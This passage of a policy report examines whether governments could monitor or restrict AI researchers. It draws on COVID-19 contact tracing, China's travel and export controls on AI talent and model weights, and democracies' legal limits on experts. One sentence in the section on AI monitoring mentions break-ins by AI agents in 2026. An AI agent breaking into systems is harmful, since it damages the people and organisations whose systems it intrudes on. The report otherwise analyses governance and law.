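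*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to the app's first year and estimated that it prevented roughly one million cases and 10,000 deaths. All these figures depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved without the app, and the two results in *Nature* differ by a factor of two. Even the lowest estimate is a large benefit from a system that gave the government almost no information about anyone's contacts.

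### How the tracking ended

Singapore's law required officials to stop collecting contact tracing data and delete it once a minister decided the systems were no longer needed. Health officials took their last upload of Bluetooth data in April 2022. In February 2023, Health Minister Ong Ye Kung said his ministry had deleted its identifiable tracing data (Ong, 2023, *Opening Remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*). But he called the system "dormant" and kept people's registration details so that it could restart quickly.

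Ministers made the formal decision only in January 2024. According to the ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), officials had deleted everything by 1 February except data from a murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case somebody challenges the conviction. Singapore kept its promise to delete the data, but the law set no deadline, so the final shutdown came 21 months after the last upload. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an independent audit because outsiders cannot verify that a government has erased its copies.

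Israel revived Shin Bet tracking in late November 2021 for carriers of the new Omicron variant. On 2 December the Supreme Court refused to stop it, citing uncertainty about the variant, but the prime minister's office announced the same day that the tracking would end at midnight. Cahane (2021), in *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*, attributes the decision to a lack of support in parliament. Ben Zion (2021), in *Israel halts controversial tech to track omicron variant*, reports that a government ombudsman had also argued that the tracking didn't work.

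These cases suggest that an end date protects people only if someone has to make a successful case for extending it. The 21-day limit did little in 2020 because the government could count on renewal, but in 2021 the government lacked the votes to renew. South Korea's powers had no end date because they were part of its ordinary law on infectious diseases.

The cases also show how easily officials find new uses for data. Israel used a counter-terrorism database to trace coronavirus contacts, and Singapore gave police access to health data. England and Wales avoided the problem by not creating a central record of contacts that anyone could request.

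### What people said they would give up

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of public attitudes, combined two online surveys with about 550,000 responses from 15 countries. The researchers surveyed 13 countries every week from March 2020 to January 2021, and in spring 2020 they put more detailed questions to 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10, including one that they would sacrifice their own rights in a crisis to protect everyone's health. The researchers counted anyone who answered 6 or more as willing.

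At the start of the pandemic, 77% of people surveyed were willing to give up some of their own rights. The share was above 80% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan. People were more protective of their privacy than of their rights in general. Across the whole weekly survey, 75% would give up some of their own rights, but only 57% would let the government use their personal data.

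Alsan and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether fear caused this willingness. Half the respondents to the detailed survey outside China, chosen at random, saw material about how quickly the virus spreads and how it can overwhelm hospitals. The researchers estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in health worries, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more worried than five people in six, made respondents 20 percentage points more willing to relax privacy protections and 22 points more likely to want a link to a contact-tracing app.

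Those large effects are scaled up from a small change. The material raised people's worries by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so seeing it increased support for relaxing privacy by less than three points. Data on actual deaths gave similar results. When weekly deaths rose in a region, people there became more worried and more willing to give up rights. These data suggest that the same one-step rise in worry made people 13 points more willing to relax privacy and 23 points more willing to suspend democratic procedures.

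Willingness fell between March and mid-June 2020, as cases dropped and people worried less. Polls by Gallup International, cited in *The effect of risk framing on support for restrictive government policy*, show a similar but slower decline. The share of people willing to sacrifice some rights fell from 75% in March to 70% in December worldwide, and from 60% to 39% in Russia.

Some groups were much less willing than others to give up rights. The poorest quarter of the population were 14 points less willing than the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had fled the North, or had close relatives who did, were also more reluctant. People who have more reason to distrust the state seem to place more value on the rights that protect them from it. Online surveys miss many very poor people, though adjusting for this barely changed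 the results.

The detailed survey also asked how many of every 100 deaths a policy would have to prevent before people supported it. Among respondents who had not seen the health material, the average answer was 49 for tracking infected people's phones and 55 for tracking everybody's. The app in England and Wales, which revealed far less information, prevented far fewer than half of the deaths. Tracking phones would probably not have prevented enough deaths to meet these thresholds, yet most people in the same survey said they would relax privacy protections.

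People also don't always act in line with what they say. Surveys before the apps appeared found strong support for using them, but in many countries fewer people installed them than governments had expected, according to *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*. In Israel, Israel Hayom reported that some people avoided carrying phones listed in their names so that the Shin Bet could not order them into quarantine.

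### How AI monitoring would differ

In 2020 people could see the danger in hospitals and in the daily death figures. The danger that someone will train a catastrophic model on a gaming computer is a prediction, and most people in the field don't believe a gaming computer could be enough. Since willingness to accept surveillance rose and fell with fear, a government would probably struggle to win support for intrusive monitoring before a disaster. Support could grow within weeks after a disaster that clearly involved AI. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are unlikely to have that effect, because they did far less harm than the pandemic.

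It would also be hard to show that monitoring AI research had worked. Wymant and colleagues could compare areas with high and low use of the contact-tracing app, but nobody could make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. If years passed without one, supporters would credit the monitoring and opponents would say there had been no danger.

People should be less likely to tolerate AI monitoring because it would have no end date. The survey questions were about giving up rights "during a crisis like the current one", so respondents who agreed were accepting something temporary. COVID-19 became less dangerous as people gained immunity, but a cheap training method would remain usable for as long as anyone remembered it. The surveys can't show whether people would accept monitoring for decades. They might grow tired of it, or get used to it and stop objecting, which seems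 to have worried the Israeli judges.

Most voters would lose nothing if only AI researchers were monitored, which probably makes them more likely to tolerate it. In the detailed survey, though, respondents were about as willing to give up their own rights (72%) as to restrict other people's (71%), which is a mild reason for doubt. But "other people" meant the public in general, and voters may feel less sympathy for a profession they blame for the danger.

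Researchers could be worse off under a surveillance programme that covered only them than under one that covered everybody, because they would have fewer allies. Israel's tracking affected everybody, and civil liberties groups, journalists and an opposition party all went to court over it. A government would face broader opposition if it had to watch the public as well as researchers.

Contact tracing also relied on cooperation. Someone who has been near an infected person usually wants to know, so a voluntary app that keeps its records on the phone can work. But a person training a forbidden model would delete such an app to stay hidden. AI monitoring would therefore have to be compulsory, like Israel's system, and could not copy the much less intrusive design used in England and Wales.

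### What each side can take from the record

Supporters of monitoring can fairly say that democracies adopted emergency surveillance and later withdrew most of it. Singapore shut its system down, and Norway replaced its app with a better one within eight months. Judges let the government act while the facts were uncertain, then demanded a statute and narrower use. The precautionary principle that Melcer relied on would also help a government that feared an AI catastrophe but couldn't prove one was coming.

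Opponents can reply that the safeguards mostly arrived after the harm. Israel's Supreme Court imposed its strict limit almost a year after tracking began, by which time many healthy people had needlessly spent days in isolation. Singapore's promise about the use of its data proved false within ten months. Verfassungsblog argues that the Israeli government had less reason to develop a civilian alternative because the Shin Bet's tool was available. An AI agency that could already read everyone's prompts might also put little effort into finding a narrower method.

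The supporters have the stronger case for a short programme after a visible disaster. The opponents' case against permanent monitoring is stronger, because governments gave up most contact-tracing systems once the virus no longer seemed to justify them, whereas the threat from a cheap algorithm might never recede. A government that still wanted to monitor AI development could at least require a new parliamentary vote for every extension, ban other uses of the data before collecting any, and let independent auditors confirm that officials had deleted it.

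## How China controls AI researchers' travel, contacts and publications

China's controls on AI researchers cover a small profession and have no announced end, unlike COVID-19 tracking, which governments aimed at whole populations and mostly ended within a few years. Officials reportedly decide whether some of the country's leading researchers may travel abroad, and new rules limit the technical help that Chinese companies and residents may give foreigners. Chinese laboratories still publish papers and release model weights for anyone to download.

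### From advice to permission

The controls seem to have begun as advice. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the advice to March. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire Chinese technology, or that the US government would detain executives as bargaining chips.

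At about the same time, almost certainly in March 2025, DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports. The Next Web's May 2026 article *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates this to March "earlier this year", but also places it shortly after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company released in January 2025.

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that the government now required some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. According to the version in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials chose them by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not always need permission.

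The Next Web also says Bloomberg reported that researchers at other private firms were surrendering their passports. The Straits Times' version mentions confiscated passports only at state-owned companies, so the claim about private firms is less certain than the approval requirement.

Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reports that in September China also began requiring the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people to the list.

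Nearly all of this reporting comes from unnamed sources. China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg on either occasion, and nobody has published the list or the criteria for being put on it. The reports are still believable, because they are consistent with each other and Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms. Some leading AI researchers probably need permission to travel, but the number could be dozens or thousands.

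Manus, an AI start-up, moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. The *Financial Times* reported that China barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country while officials investigated the sale, and in April 2026 the Chinese government told Meta to undo it. Officials objected that China had lost technology and talent to an American company, not that Manus had built something dangerous.

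### How an exit ban works

Article 11 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, in the English text published by China Daily, allows Chinese citizens to leave the country only after border officers have checked their documents and given permission. Article 12 lists people whom officers must stop, including criminal suspects and anyone whom a central government department considers a possible danger to national security or interests. This last ground does not require the person to have broken any law.

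A regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 added a ground for exit bans specific to technology. According to Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments can bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The same article of the regulation limits bans for some other offences to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one.

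The department must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to challenge it. It can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the ban is meant to protect technological security, officials could often use this exception, and a researcher might learn of the ban only at the airport.

In Xinhua's *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (2026), officials present the notice rule as a protection for travellers. How much it protects them depends on who hears their appeal. Under China's general rules on administrative disputes, someone barred by the commerce ministry can ask the same ministry to reconsider, or go to court. The courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a judge is unlikely to overrule a central ministry on national security.

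Chinese opinion on the regulation is divided. Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor in Beijing quoted in UDN's *大陸祭出入境新規 加嚴管制 915上路*, calls it necessary and urgent. According to UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, online critics complain that the regulation gives a legal basis to bans that officials used to impose opaquely, and that it delegates power to county police. The complaint about police applies less to technology bans, which only central departments can order.

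### Control without a formal ban

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise clients that the new regulation does not let officials stop someone from leaving the country solely because of their occupation or employer. If that is right, the regulation can't be the basis for the approval requirement that Bloomberg describes, which covers people who have broken no rule. None of the regulation's 19 articles requires an executive's children to get permission to go on holiday, either.

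The requirement may instead rest on the state secrets law. Under that law, people whose jobs involve secrets need approval to go abroad, and they can still need it for a time after leaving the job. The Next Web reports that employers justified collecting passports by saying the work might give staff access to state or commercial secrets. Many private companies also have Communist Party committees, which give officials another way to pass on instructions.

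Song and Guan explain that an employer's approval rules and custody of passports are legally separate from an exit ban. An employee who ignores them breaks only the employer's internal rules, and border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed one. In practice, the distinction doesn't protect an employee whose company holds her passport. She can't travel to find out whether a ban exists, and she has no written decision to appeal. The company can say it is following government guidance, while officials can say the restriction is company policy.

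These informal controls do worse than the published regulation on the five questions in the first section. They may affect fewer people than many other controls, but they apply before anyone has done wrong, and there is no known procedure for getting off the list. The published regulation would be an improvement if officials used it instead of the informal controls. The extension to families, reported two weeks after the regulation took effect, suggests that they use both.

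### Technical help across borders

China restricts work abroad through rules on outbound investment, which it published on 1 June 2026 and brought into force a month later. The rules apply to companies, organisations and individuals resident in mainland China (Avcioglu, 2026, *China's stricter outbound investment regulations take effect*). Investors may not transfer technology that China bans from export, and they need permission to transfer technology on the restricted list.

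Article 13 covers transfers through people as well as through goods and files. Han Kun's English summary lists sending technicians abroad, organising staff to work there, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training. EY's *中国对外投资监管整合升级* (2026) warns companies that any of these can count as a transfer even if no equipment, software or large batch of data leaves the country.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou opens a laboratory in Singapore and wants an engineer to teach the staff an unpublished training method. If the method is on the prohibited list, she may not teach it to them, either in person or by video call from Hangzhou. If it is on the restricted list, the company needs a licence first. If it is on neither list, Article 13 does not prohibit her from teaching it, though secrecy law or the travel controls might.

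The outbound rules are therefore much narrower than a ban on talking to foreigners. They concern investment and probably don't apply to a researcher who discusses a published paper with a colleague in Berlin. How much they restrict AI researchers depends on which AI methods are on the export lists.

Officials can also ask about contacts when someone applies to travel. Since September, immigration officers checking the purpose of a trip may demand documents and electronic data, and whoever wrote an invitation for the trip must vouch for its contents. An individual who supplies a false invitation faces a fine of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan. These checks could reveal whom a researcher going to a foreign conference plans to meet.

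### What researchers may publish

China's secrecy laws give officials wide discretion over publication. Scientific and technical information can be a state secret. Since a 2023 revision, the counter-espionage law has also covered passing on documents and data that concern national security or interests, even if they aren't classified. A researcher can't easily tell whether an unpublished learning algorithm is covered.

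The clearest cases of official approval before publication come from outside AI. In April 2020, CNN reported on notices from two Chinese universities about papers on the origin of the coronavirus. According to one notice, researchers needed approval from a university committee, the education ministry and a central government task force before submitting a paper to a journal.

A case in computer security is closer to AI. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have forbidden people to give details of unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Makers must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used program, and followed his profession's normal practice by telling the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended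 a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it had not also promptly told the ministry.

Comparable cases involving AI papers are hard to find. Officials may rarely intervene, or authors may keep quiet when they do.

China's leading AI laboratories usually publish their work openly. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a description in *Nature* of how it trained R1, and China produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications, according to Stanford figures cited by The Next Web. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies won trust and users around the world by publishing weights and designs, though they gave up some revenue. The government has good economic reasons to let them keep publishing.

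### The proposed limits on model weights

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export lists, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the rest. The draft covers the weights and source code of the most advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights), or a place in the world's top ten. Reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on what China calls "important data", which is data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety.

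The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, and would offer simple procedures such as automatic licences for open-source AI. But a new model is not yet public when its developer decides to release it, so the exemption may not cover its first release.

The government began collecting information before the rules were final. According to ChinaTalk, companies had to start registering planned transfers of the listed technologies immediately, which no earlier revision of the lists had required. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said that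 foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

So far, this looks more like a licensing system for models than censorship of papers. But it gives officials advance notice of releases, and they could later refuse permission for models they would rather keep. If they added training methods to the lists, Article 13 would cover engineers who explained those methods to foreign staff.

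### What the controls achieve and cost

Travel controls probably work best against foreign recruiters. Published papers leave out much of what an experienced team knows, such as which ideas failed and how to fix a failing training run. A foreign company can acquire that knowledge by hiring the team. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that American companies offer recruits tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so it was unsurprising that China wanted to stop its experts from leaving. The controls do less against deliberate leaks, because people can send files abroad without travelling.

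Nobody has published good evidence of how many departures the controls have prevented. The Next Web reports that AI talent migration to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but that figure is not specific to China, and the decline began years before the first travel advice. The Next Web also cites a Stanford estimate that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only 2.7% in early 2026, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in mid-2023. Chinese laboratories therefore closed most of the gap before Bloomberg reported any approval requirement for private firms.

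The controls may harm China mainly by making it harder to recruit researchers. Most AI researchers educated in China work at American institutions, and an exit ban can discourage them from returning. Walsh thinks China has done a "very good job" of attracting researchers home, but "now it seems these might be one way journeys". Students who want international careers may also leave before they become important enough for the list. If the controls deter more researchers from returning than they keep in the country, China will end up with fewer researchers than it would have without them.

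Money and opportunity can bring researchers to China without coercion. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing. Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China says that for retaining talent, "carrots are more important than sticks" (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). These are informed opinions, and it is too early for data on returnees to confirm them.

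The effect on scientific collaboration is just as uncertain. A researcher who needs permission for every trip will probably attend fewer foreign conferences, and hosts may hesitate to invite someone who might cancel at the last minute. Co-authors can keep working together online, so a fall in collaboration could take years to show up in publication counts.

### Keeping know-how is not stopping research

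China's controls are a poor template for halting dangerous AI because they are mainly meant to keep valuable knowledge and people in the country. A researcher in Hangzhou who can't fly to San Francisco can still build a more powerful model there in Hangzhou. The proposed export threshold would restrict transfers abroad but not training, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models well above it, with five to ten trillion parameters.

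The commerce ministry gives safety reasons for the October proposal, including preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Withholding the weights of a dangerous model would serve those aims if it kept terrorists from getting them. But the draft's thresholds would miss a small model trained cheaply, and travel controls don't stop a researcher from training one at home.

Some of these controls could be used either to keep know-how at home or to enforce a halt. A government that has listed its most important AI researchers and approves their trips already has part of what Barnett's scheme of regular interviews would need. To enforce a halt, though, its officials would need to ask what researchers are working on, instead of whom they are meeting and what they might give away.

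The same controls could also make an international halt harder to verify. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers, but a Chinese researcher who reported a secret government project would first need the government's permission to travel, and her husband and children might need it too.

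## Which democracies could sustain such controls

Democracies also restrict people with sensitive knowledge, though on a much smaller scale than China reportedly does. To sustain such a control, a democracy has to defend it in court and keep it through a change of government, without causing the people it covers to emigrate. It must also be able to end the control once the danger has passed. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Israel all have hostile neighbours and restrict some of their experts, but press reports often overstate how broad the restrictions are.

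### Taiwan's rule on trips to China

In February 2021 Hestia Power, a Taiwanese chip design company backed by a public research institute, unexpectedly closed, and its key technology and staff moved to Shanghai. Digitimes reports that the case prompted officials to tighten the law. Since 28 April 2023, people working on state-funded core technologies have needed government permission to travel to or through China, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

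Taiwan News described the rule as covering IT specialists in key technologies but omitted that it applies only to those whose work receives government funding. Chambers and Partners' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) adds that the rule also covers people who did such state-funded research within the past three years. Anyone covered who travels without permission faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $65,000 to $325,000).

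Published accounts don't include the number of people who need permission. Taiwan's government had no public list of core technologies for the rule's first eight months. It named 22 in December 2023 and later added ten. Someone refused permission can appeal through the ordinary administrative process and then go to court.

Some of the rule's critics wanted it stricter. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that the Economic Democracy Union, a campaign group, thought the draft covered too few people to stop the theft of trade secrets. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2022) called the legislation necessary but warned that it might restrict people in science and technology. The rule looks sustainable because it covers one destination and researchers can avoid it by declining state funding. However, the same party has held the presidency since the rule began, so it has not yet been tested by a change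 of the party in power.

### South Korea's designated specialists

*S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (Lee, 2022) reported that South Korea would make companies in 12 sectors register certain engineers, including foreigners, so that the government could monitor their travel. The statute, the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), is milder. It lets a company that holds a "strategic technology" ask the trade minister to designate some of its employees as specialists. The company may then sign contracts with them that limit moves to similar businesses abroad. Specialists do not need permission to travel.

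The employer also starts any check on a specialist's travel, by asking the ministry for their entry and exit records. It can do this if the specialist consents or there is serious concern about a leak abroad. The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) also allows a request when there is substantial reason to suspect that the specialist has broken the contract or misused the technology.

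Lee mentions critics who thought this article of the law threatened privacy. They have a point, because neither the article nor the decree's rules on it require anyone to tell the specialist about a request. An employer could also learn about private trips from the records. The law doesn't limit how many employees a company can put forward, though each application must state the reasons and the period.

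In South Korea, stealing a strategic technology for use abroad carries at least five years in prison. The courts also enforce some limits on changing jobs. In 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK Hynix memory chip researcher from working for the American company Micron until July of that year, with a penalty of 10 million won, about $7,500, for each day he disobeyed.

South Korea's law has lasted through two changes of the president's party, which is better evidence of durability than there is for Taiwan. But it may not cover AI researchers. The law firm Shin & Kim lists chips, batteries and robotics among the covered sectors, but not AI, so the government might have to add learning algorithms before an AI company could use the law.

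### Japan's new clearances

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024) sets out a clearance system that began in May 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Implements Economic Security Information Handler Evaluation System* lists AI among the affected sectors. The law covers private companies only if they agree by contract to handle information the government has designated as secret. Officials can designate the expected results of research in advance if they commission the research and the company consents. They can't use the law to classify a discovery that a company makes on its own.

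Employees must consent to the investigation. It covers criminal records, drugs, alcohol, mental disorders, debts, and the nationalities of close relatives and anyone they live with. A clearance lasts up to ten years. Officials normally give reasons for a refusal, but the employee can complain only to the head of the agency that refused. The law forbids employers to use the result for other purposes. Someone who leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years.

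Japan's system is very small so far. According to Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), agencies completed 18 assessments between 16 May and the end of 2025, none of which covered company staff. By the end of March 2026, Japan's independent inspector of public records (2026) had approved 12 secrecy designations and asked for one correction to how an agency recorded and marked its secrets.

Kyodo's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* reports that critics feared an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The Cabinet Office's outside advisers have asked the government to protect privacy and make sure the complaints procedure works. It is too early to know whether the procedure works, because the system has had only 18 cases.

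### One man's travel ban in Israel

In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear reactor, gave a British newspaper details of the country's nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. After his release in April 2004, the government forbade him to leave Israel, enter foreign embassies or go within 500 metres of a border, port or airport. +972 Magazine's *Israel renews restrictions on nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu* adds that he could not speak to journalists and that the Shin Bet monitored the foreigners he met.

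Israel's restrictions applied to one man who had already revealed secrets, and his lawyer told +972 Magazine that he knew of no similar case. His treatment is sometimes cited as a precedent for restricting experts, but it is evidence of how long a democracy can restrict an individual and provides little evidence about whether it could restrict a profession.

Amnesty International (2010) reported that the army renewed its order every six months. Israel's High Court first refused to let Vanunu leave the country in July 2004, when it still considered him a threat to national security, according to Dawn's *Whistleblower Vanunu loses bid to leave Israel*. It refused again in December 2013. Bob's *High Court* reports that the judges wanted the government to review the restrictions rigorously from time to time, but thought it had justified them for now. One reason, according to Israel Hayom's *High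 Court affirms restrictions on nuclear spy Mordechai Vanunu*, was that he might know more than he had revealed.

That reasoning could justify a lifelong ban, because Vanunu cannot prove that he has no secrets left. Index on Censorship's *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel* (2010) reports that he went back to jail that May for unauthorised meetings with foreigners, including his Norwegian girlfriend. The restrictions came up for renewal regularly, yet outlasted several governments and nearly 11 years of court challenges. An AI researcher who remembered a dangerous algorithm could face the same problem.

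### The passport cases

Americans have a stronger right to travel. The State Department refused the painter Rockwell Kent a passport because of his alleged Communist ties, and in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four. It held that freedom to travel is part of the liberty that the Constitution's due process clause protects, and that Congress had not authorised officials to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations.

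Congress had passed a law in 1950 that made it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for a passport, but it was not yet in effect when officials rejected Kent's application. The Court struck that law down in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) because it applied to every member, whatever they knew about the organisation's aims and wherever they wanted to go, even if they were applying for a passport to visit a sick relative in Ireland.

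In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Court let the State Department revoke a former CIA officer's passport because his activities were damaging national security. The officer, Philip Agee, was living abroad and had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and agents. Officials had to give him only a statement of reasons and the chance of a prompt hearing afterwards.

An American list of AI researchers who needed permission to travel would resemble the law in *Aptheker*, since it would restrict people for belonging to a profession. A narrower rule like Taiwan's might survive. In 1965 the Court allowed a ban on ordinary travel to Cuba because it depended on the destination and not on the traveller's beliefs. The closest case to *Agee* would be an order against one researcher who had announced that she would give a dangerous method to a hostile government.

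### How eight democracies compare

Countries don't count foreign AI researchers in a consistent way, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Country | Constitutional barriers | Existing controls on experts | Court review | Reliance on foreign researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Free speech; due process | Clearances, secrecy agreements, export rules for foreigners | Strong on speech, weak on clearances | Very high |
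| Germany | Freedom of research; privacy of communications | Clearances, export licences | Strong; the Constitutional Court can strike down laws | High |
| United Kingdom | Human Rights Act, which Parliament can override | Visa vetting, clearances, secrecy laws | Judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament | High |
| Netherlands | European human rights and EU law | Universities' own checks, export licences | Judges test statutes against treaties, but not the constitution | High |
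| Japan | Academic freedom; freedom to go abroad | Clearances for government secrets | The Supreme Court rarely strikes down laws | Fairly low |
| South Korea | Freedom of movement and occupation; privacy | Designated specialists, limits on job moves | The Constitutional Court can strike down laws | Fairly low |
| Taiwan | Freedom of movement, with special rules for China | Permission for trips to China | A constitutional court, hampered by vacancies since 2024 | Fairly low |
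| Israel | Right to leave, though older emergency rules survive | Individual travel bans, secrecy laws | Direct access to the High Court, which often defers on security | Low |

The United States could most plausibly sustain clearances and secrecy agreements for people who choose secret work, because its courts already accept both. An industry-wide ban on foreigners would be much harder to sustain. Germany could probably sustain a duty to report dangerous results if parliament narrowly defined the research covered.

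Britain has the fewest legal obstacles, and it could keep vetting foreign researchers through the visa system. Its main constraint would be the loss of foreign scientists. The Netherlands could probably sustain only a narrower version of its stalled screening bill, covering citizens as well as foreigners. The government had barred Iranians from certain nuclear courses and sites, but in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the ban was unlawful discrimination.

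Japan could expand its clearances slowly, as long as they cover only government secrets. South Korea's contracts seem durable because employers want them and specialists can receive benefits in return. Taiwan could keep its permission rule for China, and Israel could keep restricting individuals it can show are dangerous.

Nearly all these controls depend on something the person has accepted, such as public money, secret information, a job contract or a visa. Vanunu and Agee faced restrictions because of what they had done. Neither basis applies to someone who works at home on a gaming computer, takes no state money and has never leaked a secret. A government would need a new kind of law to control that person, and existing laws are weak evidence that the public or the courts would accept it.

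### Shared threat or legal tradition

A common enemy helps explain why governments adopt these controls and why voters tolerate them. Taiwan restricts trips to China, which claims its territory, and Taiwanese campaigners asked for more restrictions. The pandemic surveys also found that frightened people were more willing to give up rights. But threat alone does not explain which controls courts allow.

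Three passport cases from 1957 and 1958 allow something close to a fair comparison of the United States, West Germany and Japan, which all feared the Soviet Union at the time. Wilhelm Elfes, a former mayor, had criticised West Germany's reunification policy while abroad. The Constitutional Court held that the constitution protected his freedom to leave the country, but that officials could still refuse him a passport under an ordinary law. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the refusal of a passport to Kei Hoashi, a former member of parliament who wanted to attend an economic conference in Moscow. Only the American court ruled for the traveller, less than three months before the Japanese ruling.

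The law also limited such controls in Israel, which faced a greater military threat than most democracies. Amnesty International reports that in 2004 officials considered holding Vanunu without trial after his sentence ended, but the attorney general rejected this as illegal. Officials restricted his movements instead.

Threat therefore seems to explain the demand for controls better than legal tradition does, though legal tradition seems to better explain their form. This conclusion is tentative because eight countries are too few to separate the two causes. Taiwan and Israel, for example, have both dangerous neighbours and laws left over from long emergencies.

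The danger from an AI algorithm that needs little computing power does not come from one country. Voters might support stopping engineers from taking secrets to a rival, since they can see whom the rule protects them from. They would have less reason to support stopping the same engineers from doing research at home, especially if they thought the rival would carry on. Competition with China could therefore increase support for controls but reduce support for halting research.

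### Paying people to stay

The alternative is to persuade researchers to stay. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that democracies became centres of science partly because talented people could come and go freely. It recommends more research funding and fewer bureaucratic obstacles. Where the public has paid for someone's training or access to advanced models, it would also allow cooling-off periods before they join a rival, repayment clauses, or a duty to report later jobs.

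Those conditions are themselves mild controls on people, and a long cooling-off period could end a researcher's career in a fast-moving field. The conditions would still be easier to defend than an exit ban, because she would know the terms before accepting the money and could leave if she met them.

South Korea uses incentives alongside its contracts. The Ministry of Justice's *기업의 해외인재유치를 돕는다! K-Tech Pass 신규 트랙 개시* (2026) describes a scheme that offers leading foreign specialists a visa within two weeks, a 50% cut in income tax for up to ten years, and the right to apply for permanent residence after three years. These incentives may attract people who would avoid a country that only restricted them.

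Money may also keep experts away from dangerous work. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian scientists after the Soviet collapse. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those who had received Western research grants were less willing. The scientists were only describing what they might do, and grants may have gone to people who already preferred the West.

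Incentives for researchers to stay would not halt AI research, and better funding would probably speed it up. A government that wanted a halt would have to pay researchers to do something else. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion annually. The most sought-after researchers would want far more, but a rich country could afford it. It could not make the same offer to the millions of people who know the technical basics, and officials would not know which of them to pay if any of them could train a dangerous model at home.
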